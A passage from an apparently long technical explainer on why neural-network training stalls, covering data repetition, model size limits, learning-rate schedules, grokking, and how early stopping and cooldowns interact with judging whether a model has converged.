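When no more data is available, stronger regularization can postpone the plateau. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, gave a lower loss than Kim and colleagues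 estimated for a single, infinitely large model. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on how often data can usefully be repeated may be too strict for runs that use it.

Repetition can also go unnoticed in a dataset used for only one pass of training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which repeated documents made up 10 percent of the tokens. At the largest scale, the model trained with the most harmful number of repeats performed only as well as a model trained without the repeated documents would have with two thirds of the computation.

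These results concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Repetition can be the better choice in fine-tuning, the shorter, task-specific training that follows. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several passes over a small set of examples with long written-out reasoning beat one pass over a larger set of such examples, with the same number of training steps.

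### Models that are too small

A model's size limits how low its loss can go, however much new data it gets. Researchers often describe this with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work,

$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. More data shrinks only the last term. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, fitted the size term to the larger Pythia models and kept the published values for the rest. By their fit, a model with 160 million parameters that has trained on 300 billion tokens has 0.25 left to gain from data, while its size costs it 1.14. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.04, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.18.

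The formula describes a slow approach to a floor, but Godey and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training. The 160-million-parameter model's perplexity on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6 to 73.4 percent. Overfitting cannot explain the decline, because the loss also rose on text sampled from the training data. A high learning rate cannot explain it either, because Pythia's rate was falling at the time.

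One proposed explanation for plateaus in small models involves the last layer, which computes the scores of tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a list of only $d$ numbers representing the preceding text. If $d$ is small, many combinations of scores are impossible. To find out when this matters, researchers took large trained models, kept everything else fixed and trained new last layers of limited rank, which has the same effect as a small $d$. Performance fell noticeably once the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. In the small Pythia models, the last layer also changed abruptly at about the time the loss rose, and the lists of numbers for different texts became very similar.

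This bottleneck is a good explanation for a high floor but not for a decline, because the earlier, better checkpoints had the same $d$. The abrupt change in the last layer coincides with the decline and could be a symptom of it. The model with 410 million parameters also got worse, although its representations did not become as similar. Small models also do not always decline. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter. They did a separate run for each amount of data, lowering the learning rate to zero each time, and perplexity kept falling as the amount increased. An instability specific to Pythia's training, to which narrow models are more susceptible, would fit the evidence about as well as the bottleneck does.

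When a model has reached its capacity on new data, its training and validation losses level off together. Slow power-law learning looks the same over a short stretch of training, so the most reliable test is to train a larger model on the same data. If the larger model's loss keeps falling where the smaller model's has stopped, the data still contained patterns that the smaller model had not learned.

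### A learning rate close to zero

A learning rate schedule can also stop progress before the model reaches a minimum. Ignoring warmup, the last tenth of a linear decay to zero contributes only 1 percent of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth of a cosine decay contributes 0.16 percent. Once the noise has gone, the curve is flat because the parameters have almost stopped moving.

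In the earlier example with one steep and one flat direction, suppose the learning rate has fallen to 0.0001 while the flat direction still has an excess loss of 0.1. Another 1,500 steps at that rate would lower the loss by 0.00003. If an engineer raises the rate to 0.1, noise in the steep direction adds 0.026 to the loss within a few dozen steps. The flat direction starts to improve again, and after about 1,500 steps the loss has returned to its level before the increase. After 10,000 steps, the flat direction's excess loss is down to 0.014, and a new cooldown can remove most of the noise.

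Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared language models that went through a second training stage on selected data. Some had cut their learning rate to 10 percent of its peak in the first stage, while another kept the full rate and lowered it only in the second. The models with the early cut finished with losses 0.038 to 0.059 higher at 1 billion parameters and 0.057 to 0.084 higher at 8 billion. After an early cut, holding the rate at 10 percent gave a lower loss than reducing it further to zero. These models could still improve but were learning too slowly.

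Yano and colleagues did not raise the learning rate again after cutting it. Wen and colleagues raised it again after each cooldown in their WSD-S runs. Those runs did about as well as separately planned cosine runs, so at least in those experiments the temporary rise in loss did no lasting harm.

A halted run is easy to recognise from its learning-rate log. Training and validation loss are flat and unusually smooth, and successive checkpoints are nearly identical, so averaging them does not improve the model.

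### Grokking and double descent

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then improves abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues named the effect in a 2022 paper on small Transformers that learned tables of arithmetic operations. When a network trained on half the table for division modulo a prime, its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Weight decay made the network generalize from less data.

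Small, steady gains show up in averages over many checkpoints and can be predicted from the first part of the run. Before grokking, however, validation accuracy may show no trend, and a curve fitted to the plateau would not predict the jump. The change inside the network is less sudden. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network learning modular addition had gradually built up the general solution before its validation accuracy jumped.

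In epoch-wise double descent, the validation error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues described it in 2019 in image classifiers, and it was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz later attributed it to parts of the network that learn at different speeds and can overfit at different times.

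A small calculation shows how this works. In one direction of parameter space, let $s$ be the validation loss from what the model has yet to learn, and $v$ the loss it will have once it has fitted all the noise in the training data. If a fraction $u$ of the distance to the training minimum remains, the average validation loss from that direction is

$$s\,u^2 + v\,(1-u)^2.$$

Training shrinks $u$ from 1 to 0, so the loss first falls and then rises to $v$. With a fast direction ($s = 1$, $v = 0.5$) and a direction that learns 100 times more slowly ($s = 0.5$, $v = 0.05$), the total loss falls from 1.5 to 0.82, rises to 0.95 while the fast direction fits noise, and then falls to 0.55 as the slow direction learns. Stopping at the first minimum would miss the lower one. The training loss falls throughout, with no sign of either turn.

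Both effects require a training set that the network can fit almost completely over many passes, which a language model that sees each text once does not have. Even when text is repeated, the loss does not usually recover after rising. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the loss of five models began to rise, and none had recovered by 32 passes. Good regularization may also prevent the temporary rise in loss. Kim and colleagues cite theory on regression in which well-tuned regularization removes the corresponding rise as model size increases. Researchers have also produced grokking outside arithmetic, but often under unusual conditions. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes it in a classifier of handwritten digits that had very large initial parameters and few training images. The hope of grokking alone is therefore a poor reason to prolong a large run.

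### Image features that lose their detail

A run can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Meta trained *DINOv3* (2025), an image model with 6.7 billion parameters, without labels and at a constant learning rate, intending to continue for as long as results improved. The model produces a list of numbers, called features, for each small patch of an image and another for the whole image. Classification, which used the whole-image features, improved throughout. Segmentation, which marks the outlines of objects and relies on the patch features, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

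The patch features had become more and more like the features of the whole picture, so they said less about what was in each place. To repair this, the developers added a loss that compares the current model with an earlier checkpoint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\|^2.$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current patch features, scaled to length one, and those of $X_G$ come from the earlier checkpoint. Each product contains the similarity of every patch to every other. The features can therefore keep changing as long as the similarities stay the same.

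The developers applied this only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. The score on ADE20k, a standard segmentation test that measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 50.3 to 53.6, or to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint processed the images at twice the resolution. Classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.2 to 88.0 percent. A reference checkpoint from step 100,000 worked as well as one from step 200,000, but one from step 1,000,000 did worse because its patch features had already deteriorated, so the repair works best when an early checkpoint has been kept.

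*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same remedy, with a reference checkpoint from before the decline. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the remedy's effects depended on model size and the reference features.

### Language models that become harder to fine-tune

Springer and colleagues reported a similar conflict in language models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was about 3 percent worse at following instructions and 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

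These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later one had also trained at a lower rate. To separate the effect of longer training from that of the lower rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch and lowered the rate to zero in each. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, until the damage outweighed the gains from pretraining. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on several tasks, even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model.

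The curvature of the loss offers an explanation. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance $r$ in a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,r^2.$$

A model in a sharply curved region therefore forgets more for the same amount of change, and a low learning rate lets a model settle in such regions. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute this forgetting to the decay rather than the number of tokens alone. In two public models trained with a WSD schedule, an estimate of the curvature stayed level during the constant phase and rose sharply in the cooldown. They also measured forgetting after fine-tuning in one of the models, SmolLM3, and it jumped at the same point. They say they cannot claim causality. Their account is compatible with the results from the small models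 that all decayed to zero, since a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

Experiments that changed the schedule support them. When Yano and colleagues left out the decay, the loss after pretraining was 0.071 higher for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.127 higher for one with 8 billion. After fine-tuning, these models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best models with decay. The 0.3-point lead is small, but they found the same reversal after 2 trillion tokens, with a lead of 0.7 points. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the cooldown in a model with 60 million parameters. A cooldown lasting 20 percent of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest they tried, 5 percent, gave the best balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones.

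Other remedies keep the cooldown. Watts and colleagues used an optimizer that looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Fine-tuning on program code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the same result on the code. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when fine-tuning begins gradually or includes some pretraining data.

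Fine-tuning can go on too long. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on an instruction-following test before fine-tuning on a support task, 0.73 after two epochs, and 0.34 after eight. Scores on the tasks the models were learning generally held steady over the extra epochs, so they did not reveal the decline in other abilities.

### Signs and remedies

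The first row of the table describes the plateau of slow gains and learning-rate noise, for comparison.

| Cause | Training loss | Effect of a cooldown | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning at a high learning rate | Falls slowly, under noise | Quick drop in validation loss | Train longer, then cool down |
| Data used up | Keeps falling while validation loss does not | Smaller gain than with new data | New data, stronger weight decay, averaging several models' predictions |
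| Model too small | Levels off with validation loss, or rises | Removes noise but does not lower the floor | A larger model on the same data |
| Learning rate near zero | Flat and smooth | None, as little noise is left | Raise the rate or return to an earlier checkpoint, then cool down again |
| Grokking or double descent | Near zero, or still falling | Probably delays the recovery | Weight decay, more data |
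| Another measure gets worse | Usually keeps falling | Lowers the loss but can make fine-tuning harder | Track that measure and keep earlier checkpoints |

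## Early stopping while the learning rate is still falling

Early stopping with a patience rule can end a run that would have kept improving, because any long enough pause in improvement triggers it. This mistake does more harm while the learning rate is still falling, because the run also misses the drop in noise that the rest of the schedule would have brought.

### The patience rule

Let $v_t$ be the validation score at evaluation $t$, with higher scores being better. (For a loss, reverse the sign.) The rule keeps a reference score $B$ and checks whether each new score beats it by more than a minimum improvement $\delta$:

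$$v_t > B + \delta.$$

If the validation score $v_t$ improves on the reference score, it becomes the new reference and a counter resets to zero. Otherwise, the counter goes up by one, and training stops when the counter reaches the patience $N$. Engineers then usually keep the checkpoint with the best score instead of the last one.

The minimum improvement can be a fixed amount or a fraction of the best score so far. The training software from Wolfram offers both and uses a fixed amount of zero by default. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) also use zero in *Don't stop me now*, a study of stopping rules. In their version a tie does not count as an improvement, so training stops at the first evaluation $t > N$ for which

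$$v_{t-N} \ge \max(v_{t-N+1}, \dots, v_t).$$

With a positive $\delta$, the rule stops even a smooth run once the loss falls by less than $\delta$ over $N$ evaluations. In the earlier power-law example, with an evaluation every 1,000 steps, a patience of 5 and a $\delta$ of 0.005 would end training after about 80,000 steps. Another 80,000 steps would have lowered the loss by 0.05, ten times $\delta$.

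### Prechelt's criteria

The classic measurements of what early stopping costs come from Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*. Prechelt compared 14 criteria of three types. Two of them use the generalization loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error $E_{va}$ exceeds the lowest one so far, $E_{opt}$:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

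- $GL_\alpha$ stops when the generalization loss exceeds $\alpha$.
- $PQ_\alpha$ stops when the generalization loss divided by the training progress exceeds $\alpha$. Progress is the amount, in parts per thousand, by which the average training error over the last five epochs exceeds the lowest error in those epochs.
- $UP_s$ stops when the validation error has risen $s$ times in a row, with one check every five epochs.

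The idea behind $PQ$ is that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while training error is still falling quickly. Prechelt also stopped every run when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs, and always kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

Prechelt trained small networks 1,296 times on 12 practical problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each, and recorded when each of 14 stopping criteria would have ended each run. The table shows five of them, with time and error relative to $GL_2$. The last column gives the share of runs in which the criterion led to the lowest validation error of all 14.

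| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Going from $UP_2$ to $PQ_3$ takes four times as much training and lowers the test error by just under 4 percent. That is a little under 2 percent per doubling of training time, about the same as the late gains in much larger models. Part of the extra time was wasted, since runs using $PQ_3$ lasted on average about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint they kept.

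*Early Stopping*, Prechelt's practical guide based on the same runs, recommends a fast stopping criterion unless a 4 percent improvement is worth four times as much training. It also describes an irregular validation curve from a network that classified types of glass. The validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, but stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given up only a 1.1 percent improvement in validation error.

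Prechelt's training method, RPROP, updates the parameters once per epoch using all the training data, so none of these bumps came from batch noise. RPROP also adjusts the step size for each parameter during training, so there was no learning rate schedule. The measured trade-off therefore applies to training small networks that eventually overfit, which is different from a long run with noisy gradients and slow gains.

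### False stops during slow gains

Suppose a run has had $m$ evaluations on a flat stretch, and the scores differ only by independent noise. After $N$ more evaluations, each of the $m+N$ scores is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the last $N$ contain no new best is therefore

$$\frac{m}{m+N}.$$

With $m = 20$ and $N = 5$, this is 80 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take a patience of 180.

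A slight upward trend helps less than one might expect. The next table gives the same probability, again for $m = 20$ and $N = 5$, when the true score improves steadily and the noise is normally distributed.

| True gain per evaluation, as a share of the noise's standard deviation | Chance of no new best in 5 evaluations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1/27 | 63% |
| 1/10 | 38% |

The middle row is the power-law run after 100,000 steps, with a noise of 0.02 in each measured loss. The reference score is usually high partly by chance. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, and at 1/27 of a standard deviation per evaluation, the mean takes 50 evaluations to rise that far. Gains on a power-law curve also keep shrinking, so if the measurement noise stays the same, any fixed patience will eventually end the run, however much the model has left to learn.

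When a run stops on a plateau depends largely on chance. With a patience of 5, 17 percent of runs stop at the sixth evaluation, half by the ninth, and 93 percent by the fifteenth, counting from the first evaluation of the plateau. One run can therefore last more than twice as long as an identical run on the same plateau. If the true score is slowly rising, the two also end with different scores.

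This helps explain why early stopping ended Popel and Bojar's translation runs at such different times when only the random seed changed. The final BLEU scores also varied widely. Popel and Bojar give no figures, but say the best results would have required a very large $N$ and a very small $\delta$. This is because their runs gained only 0.006 BLEU per hourly checkpoint late in training, and at that rate even a noise-free curve takes about 17 evaluations to gain 0.1 BLEU.

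Their inverse square-root decay did little to prevent false stops. Late in training, it lowered the learning rate so slowly that a run would have behaved within the patience window almost as if the rate were constant.

Some of Prechelt's criteria cope better with noise. On a flat stretch, the chance that $s+1$ given scores in a row each get worse is $1/(s+1)!$, or one in six for $UP_2$ and one in 120 for $UP_4$. How well the $GL$ criteria work depends on the size of the noise. In the power-law example with a total loss of 2.75, the next evaluation after 20 noisy ones would trigger $GL_1$ more often than not. $GL_5$ would trigger only at a loss about five standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens by chance, but it would still catch severe overfitting. Prechelt's additional rule on training progress is less suitable. If each epoch is replaced by one evaluation per 1,000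 steps, the rule would end even a noise-free version of this run after about 380,000 steps.

### Full runs compared with stopped ones

Apicella and colleagues measured the cost of false stops by training every model to the end of its planned run and working out afterwards where early stopping would have ended it. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and a ResNet-50 on two image collections. The patience was 20 epochs. For each run they calculated the relative shortfall

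$$\Delta = \frac{m^* - m}{m^*},$$

where $m$ is the test score of the chosen checkpoint and $m^*$ the best test score at any epoch of the full run.

For models trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in 20 exceeded. The score is macro-F1, which measures classification performance on each class and averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

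| Data | Measure used to stop and to choose | Choice from the full run | Choice after early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Tabular | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| Images | Macro-F1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Images | Cross-entropy | 0.210 | 0.210 |

On the tabular data, macro-F1 worked better for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run but worse for deciding when to stop. On the images, stopping made no visible difference. Every shortfall is partly due to chance, because $m^*$ is the highest of up to 20,000 noisy test scores. This inflates both columns, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

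The tabular runs were a harsh test of early stopping. A patience of 20 epochs was only 0.1 percent of the planned run, or about 240 training steps on the smallest datasets. Those datasets left only about 135 examples for validation, so a single example changed accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy could not show smaller improvements, and epochs that only tied the best score counted toward the patience limit. A single example can change macro-F1 even more when its class has only a handful of examples.

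One image result was much worse. For ResNet-50 models trained with C-Loss, a bounded loss meant to be less sensitive to mislabelled examples, stopping by macro-F1 raised the 95th-percentile shortfall from 0.037 to 0.972. At least some of these runs must have stopped when the model had learned almost nothing. But early stopping sometimes helped a little. For tabular models trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy, with C-Loss as the validation measure, it lowered the shortfall from 0.193 to 0.163, perhaps because it excluded some bad late checkpoints.

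The tabular experiments kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout, so they show that a short patience can hurt performance at a constant rate, but not how much a falling rate would change the result. Apicella and colleagues themselves warn that other schedules or patience values could alter how the validation measures compare. Popel and Bojar describe their experience with a falling rate but give no numbers.

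### Stopping by loss or by metric

Loss and accuracy can lead to opposite decisions about when to stop. Suppose a classifier gets 95 percent of the validation examples right and becomes more confident in all its predictions. Its probability for the correct answer rises from 0.90 to 0.98 on the examples it gets right, and falls from 0.05 to 0.005 on those it gets wrong. The first change lowers the average loss by 0.081 and the second raises it by 0.115, so the loss rises by 0.034 while accuracy stays the same. If the model also corrected a few of its mistakes, accuracy would improve and the loss could still rise.

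This probably happened in Apicella and colleagues' image experiments, where the models trained without data augmentation and could easily overfit. In models trained with cross-entropy, choosing a checkpoint by validation cross-entropy gave a 95th-percentile shortfall in accuracy of 0.183, both for full runs and with early stopping. Choosing by accuracy gave 0.018 for full runs and 0.030 with early stopping. Since the shortfall when choosing by cross-entropy was the same either way, early stopping doesn't seem to have increased it. The lowest loss came when accuracy was still far from its best.

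On the tabular data, early stopping always gave the smallest shortfall in macro-F1 when it monitored the same loss function that the model was trained on. The loss can reflect small gains in probability that don't change a coarse score.

An engineer can use one measure to decide when to stop training and another to choose a checkpoint, such as stopping based on the loss and then picking the checkpoint with the best task score. Apicella and colleagues suggested studying such combinations but did not test them.

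A combined loss can hide progress on individual tasks. In *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, Butterworth and Spindler (2026) trained Zoobot, a network that answers ten questions about the shape of a galaxy, such as whether it has spiral arms. They summed the validation losses for all ten questions and stopped training after eight epochs without improvement, because they took this to mean that the model had essentially stopped learning. They concede that it could still have been improving on some questions while stagnating or getting worse on others. If the ten losses are equally noisy and their noise is independent, the noise in the sum is about three times that of a single loss, so a gain that would be clear on one question's curve can be too small to see in the total.

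### What stopping leaves undone

When a patience rule ends a run partway through its schedule, the noise from the current learning rate remains in the model and raises its loss. The next table gives estimates of this extra loss, assuming that the noise is proportional to the current rate and ignoring the warmup. They are based on the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, in which noise at the peak rate added about 0.066 to the loss.

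| Share of the planned run completed | Linear decay | Cosine decay | WSD with a 20% linear cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

Stopping a WSD run before its cooldown can therefore miss an improvement about twice as large as the one Huang and colleagues' similarly sized model got from its last doubling of training data.

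A false stop is most likely under WSD, because the loss looks flat for much of the constant phase. For example, a patience of a few thousand steps could easily have ended the Daedalus-150M run before its cooldown. Once a cooldown begins, the loss usually drops fast enough to reach new lows, so early stopping is unlikely to trigger.

It is safer for the patience rule to start the cooldown than to end the run. The engineer saves a checkpoint just before the cooldown, then lowers the learning rate to zero over another 10 or 20 percent of the steps taken so far. If the plateau was real, this adds a little extra training. If the model was still improving slowly, it misses some of those gains but still benefits from the drop in noise, and training can later resume from the checkpoint. The same approach works for an interrupted linear or cosine run, with the cooldown starting from whatever rate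 the run had reached.

If there is no time for a cooldown, averaging checkpoints can recover some of the missed improvement. A run that stops under a patience rule has just produced $N$ checkpoints on what looks like a plateau. Their average may well be better than the single highest-scoring checkpoint, whose lead is partly due to chance.

### Lowering the learning rate at a plateau

Some software uses a patience rule to lower the learning rate. When the validation loss has not improved for a set number of epochs, the software multiplies the rate by a factor such as one half and continues training. This automates the old practice of cutting the rate by hand when a learning curve flattens.

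*SlotFlow* (Houba, Giarda and Speri, 2025) describes a run that used both kinds of rule. SlotFlow is a network that estimates the number and properties of overlapping waves in a signal, a problem that arises in gravitational-wave astronomy. The run used Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.0001, which was halved after plateaus, with a patience of six epochs. A separate early-stopping rule could end the run before its limit of 300 epochs.

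| Epochs | Learning rate as a share of the initial rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 69 | 1 |
| 69 to 114 | 1/2 |
| 114 to 136 | 1/4 |
| 136 to 176 | 1/8 |
| 176 to 187, when training stopped | 1/16 |

The loss fell from about −4 to −17 in the first 70 epochs and to about −19 by epoch 175. (It can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can be greater than one.) Stopping at the first plateau would have missed nearly all of the second drop. Training and validation losses stayed within 0.1 of each other throughout, so overfitting was not a reason to stop there.

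Houba and colleagues report no comparison run without the cuts, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the lower rates and how much from 118 more epochs of training. The cuts also limited how far the parameters could move, because the learning rates after epoch 69 add up to the same total as 34 epochs at the initial rate. If the parameters still had far to move along the flat directions at epoch 69, a later first cut might have given a better model, as Wu and colleagues' work on greedy schedules suggests.

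A false alarm does less harm when it lowers the learning rate than when it stops the run, because training continues. But it is just as likely, and several in a row can bring the learning rate close to zero while the model still has much to learn. If early stopping and the rule that lowers the rate use the same loss, early stopping needs a longer patience, or the run will end before the first cut. The extra patience should give the model enough time to settle after each cut, which takes more steps at a lower rate.

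### When early stopping is worthwhile

Early stopping makes the most sense when a model passes many times over a small dataset and its validation loss clearly rises, as it did for the larger models in Chai and Xiong's experiments with repeated text. The benefit shrinks as data becomes plentiful. In a statistical theory that Amari, Murata and colleagues developed in the 1990s, early stopping improves results on new data only slightly in the limit of very many examples, provided the network can represent the true pattern. This holds even if the ideal stopping point is known.

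With a small dataset, it also takes little compute to use the stopping point to plan a second run. Prechelt suggests finding a reasonable training time with a validation set, then training again from scratch on all the data, including the validation examples. The second run could also use a schedule that brings the learning rate to zero at its planned end. The best length may change under the new schedule, so it is worth trying a few lengths before adding the validation set to the training data.

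Limited computing time can justify stopping even when the model is still improving. Butterworth and Spindler trained 24 versions of Zoobot, each taking between 13 minutes and almost eight hours. On the full dataset, simple flips of the training images often gave about the same accuracy as the original, more elaborate alterations, in under five hours instead of nearly eight. For a project comparing many settings, saving those hours can matter more than getting a slightly better model. Early stopping ended SlotFlow's single run after about 190 hours on four processors. At that rate, the remaining 113 planned epochs would have taken more than four more days.

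Stopping times are less reliable for measuring how long a model needs to learn, which Butterworth and Spindler also use them for. Dividing their total training times by the time per epoch gives about 67 epochs for the version with the original image alterations on a quarter of the data, 42 on half and 67 on all of it. More data could conceivably have had such an uneven effect, but with one run per setting, it is at least as plausible that the run on half the data stopped too early. That run may also have had less chance to improve than the other two.

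## How to judge whether a model has converged

A patience rule detects only that a score has stopped improving. This is not enough to show whether the model has converged, partly because people use "converged" in different senses. They may mean that the validation curve is flat, that the parameters have settled and would not reach better values with more training, or that further training is not worth the time and compute.

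One run can fit some of these descriptions and not others. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) fits a formula to the loss of a 594-million-parameter language model trained on batches of 4 million tokens. By that formula, a run at a constant learning rate of 0.0002 has a loss of 2.737 after 60,000 steps and improves by only 0.001 over the next 1,000. The loss curve is nearly flat, but the parameters have not settled. Another 60,000 steps would lower the loss by 0.035, and a cooldown would lower it by up to 0.08.

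After the cooldown the parameters barely move, but only because the learning rate is close to zero. Whether to train further depends on the purpose of the run. A team testing dozens of settings might sensibly stop this run at 20,000 steps, while the curve is still visibly falling, but a company that expects millions of users might continue well past 60,000.

### Measuring the noise first

Tests of convergence compare two losses, so the engineer first needs to know how much they can differ by chance. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a 25-million-parameter model from three random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.001 in the loss. Huang and colleagues reported a similar figure, at most 0.0014, for a larger model. The difference in loss between two such runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times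 that of a single run, so a gap of less than about 0.004 could easily be chance.

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half the measured value to six times it. Each additional seed requires another full run, which is practical only for small models, and a small model's noise may not match a large one's.

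For two checkpoints of the same run, cooling one checkpoint twice, with the data in a different order each time, takes less compute. It requires only one extra cooldown and shows how much the test result itself varies. It does not show how a run from another seed would have ended, which matters when comparing two methods. Measuring the scatter between neighbouring checkpoints takes almost no compute, but the scatter includes jitter that a cooldown would mostly remove.

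### Cooling copies of two checkpoints

The most direct test starts from two checkpoints far apart in the constant phase, say at 20,000 and 40,000 steps. The engineer runs the same cooldown on a copy of each and compares the final losses. The cooldown removes most of the learning-rate noise, so the difference shows how much the model learned between the two checkpoints.

The cooldowns should have the same number of steps. With 4,000 steps each, Tissue and colleagues' formula gives final losses of 2.756 and 2.699, a gap of 0.057. If the later copy got 8,000 steps, the gap would be 0.070, with the extra 0.013 coming from the longer cooldown. Cooldowns proportional to the length of the run are suited instead to finding out what each run would have achieved if it had ended there.

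Meterez and colleagues used proportional cooldowns for their WSD baseline. They branched off a copy at 90 percent of each planned length and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero over the last 10 percent, so the main run can continue unaffected. For lengths that double from 1 to 32 times the Chinchilla amount, the five shorter branches add just under 10 percent to the compute needed for the longest run.

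The test can give a wrong result if a copy's cooldown begins shortly after a chance spike in the loss. In their river-valley experiments, Wen and colleagues found that the exact length of the cooldown mattered little as long as it was near 10 percent of training and did not start just after such a spike. Changing the data during the cooldown also spoils the comparison, unless both copies get the same new data and neither has trained on it before.

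A gap measures past progress, so to forecast the gain from the next doubling, the engineer has to assume that gains will keep shrinking at about the same rate. In this example, that gives roughly 0.04. If the gap is no larger than the noise, the run has probably stopped improving at its current learning rate. It might still improve at a lower one, for example if the valley has become narrower, so a moderate cut is worth testing before giving up.

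### Comparing averaged checkpoints

Averaging checkpoints removes much of the noise without any extra training. The engineer averages the parameters over a stretch of training before each of the two points, then compares the averaged models. If the checkpoints are already on disk, this takes minutes, so the engineer can repeat it throughout a run.

An average over recent steps lags behind the run, so the number of steps averaged should grow as training goes on. An average over the last tenth of training reflects roughly where the run was 5 percent earlier. On Tissue and colleagues' curve, this lag raises the part of the loss that shrinks with training by about 3 percent at every point, or 0.004 at step 40,000. Averaging over a fixed number of steps would raise the earlier model's loss more than the later model's and exaggerate the progress between them.

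Averages from very early in a run can exaggerate it too. Meterez and colleagues' averaged model did worse than separately tuned cosine runs at the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, but it kept up with them later in training. Averaging is also uninformative once the learning rate has nearly reached zero. A practical compromise is to track the averages and cool a pair of copies only when the averages seem to have levelled off.

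### Loss laws that include the schedule

A formula fitted to the loss curve can forecast gains beyond the last checkpoint. An ordinary power law in the number of steps does this badly when the learning rate changes, so Tissue and colleagues added a term for the schedule:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2,$$

$$S_1=\eta_1+\dots+\eta_s,\qquad S_2=\sum_{k=1}^{s}\left(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{s-k}\right)(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k).$$

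$S_1$ is the summed learning rate and represents lasting progress. $S_2$ measures how far the rate has fallen. Each cut in the rate adds to $S_2$ at every later step, with a weight that is multiplied by $\lambda$ each time. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.999, so a cut's contribution builds up over a few thousand steps to a total of 1,000 times the size of the cut.

They introduced this delay because the loss kept falling for a while after the learning rate started rising again. Changing the length of Adam's average of squared gradients did not change the delay, and they could not find its root cause.

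For the 594-million-parameter model, the fit was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

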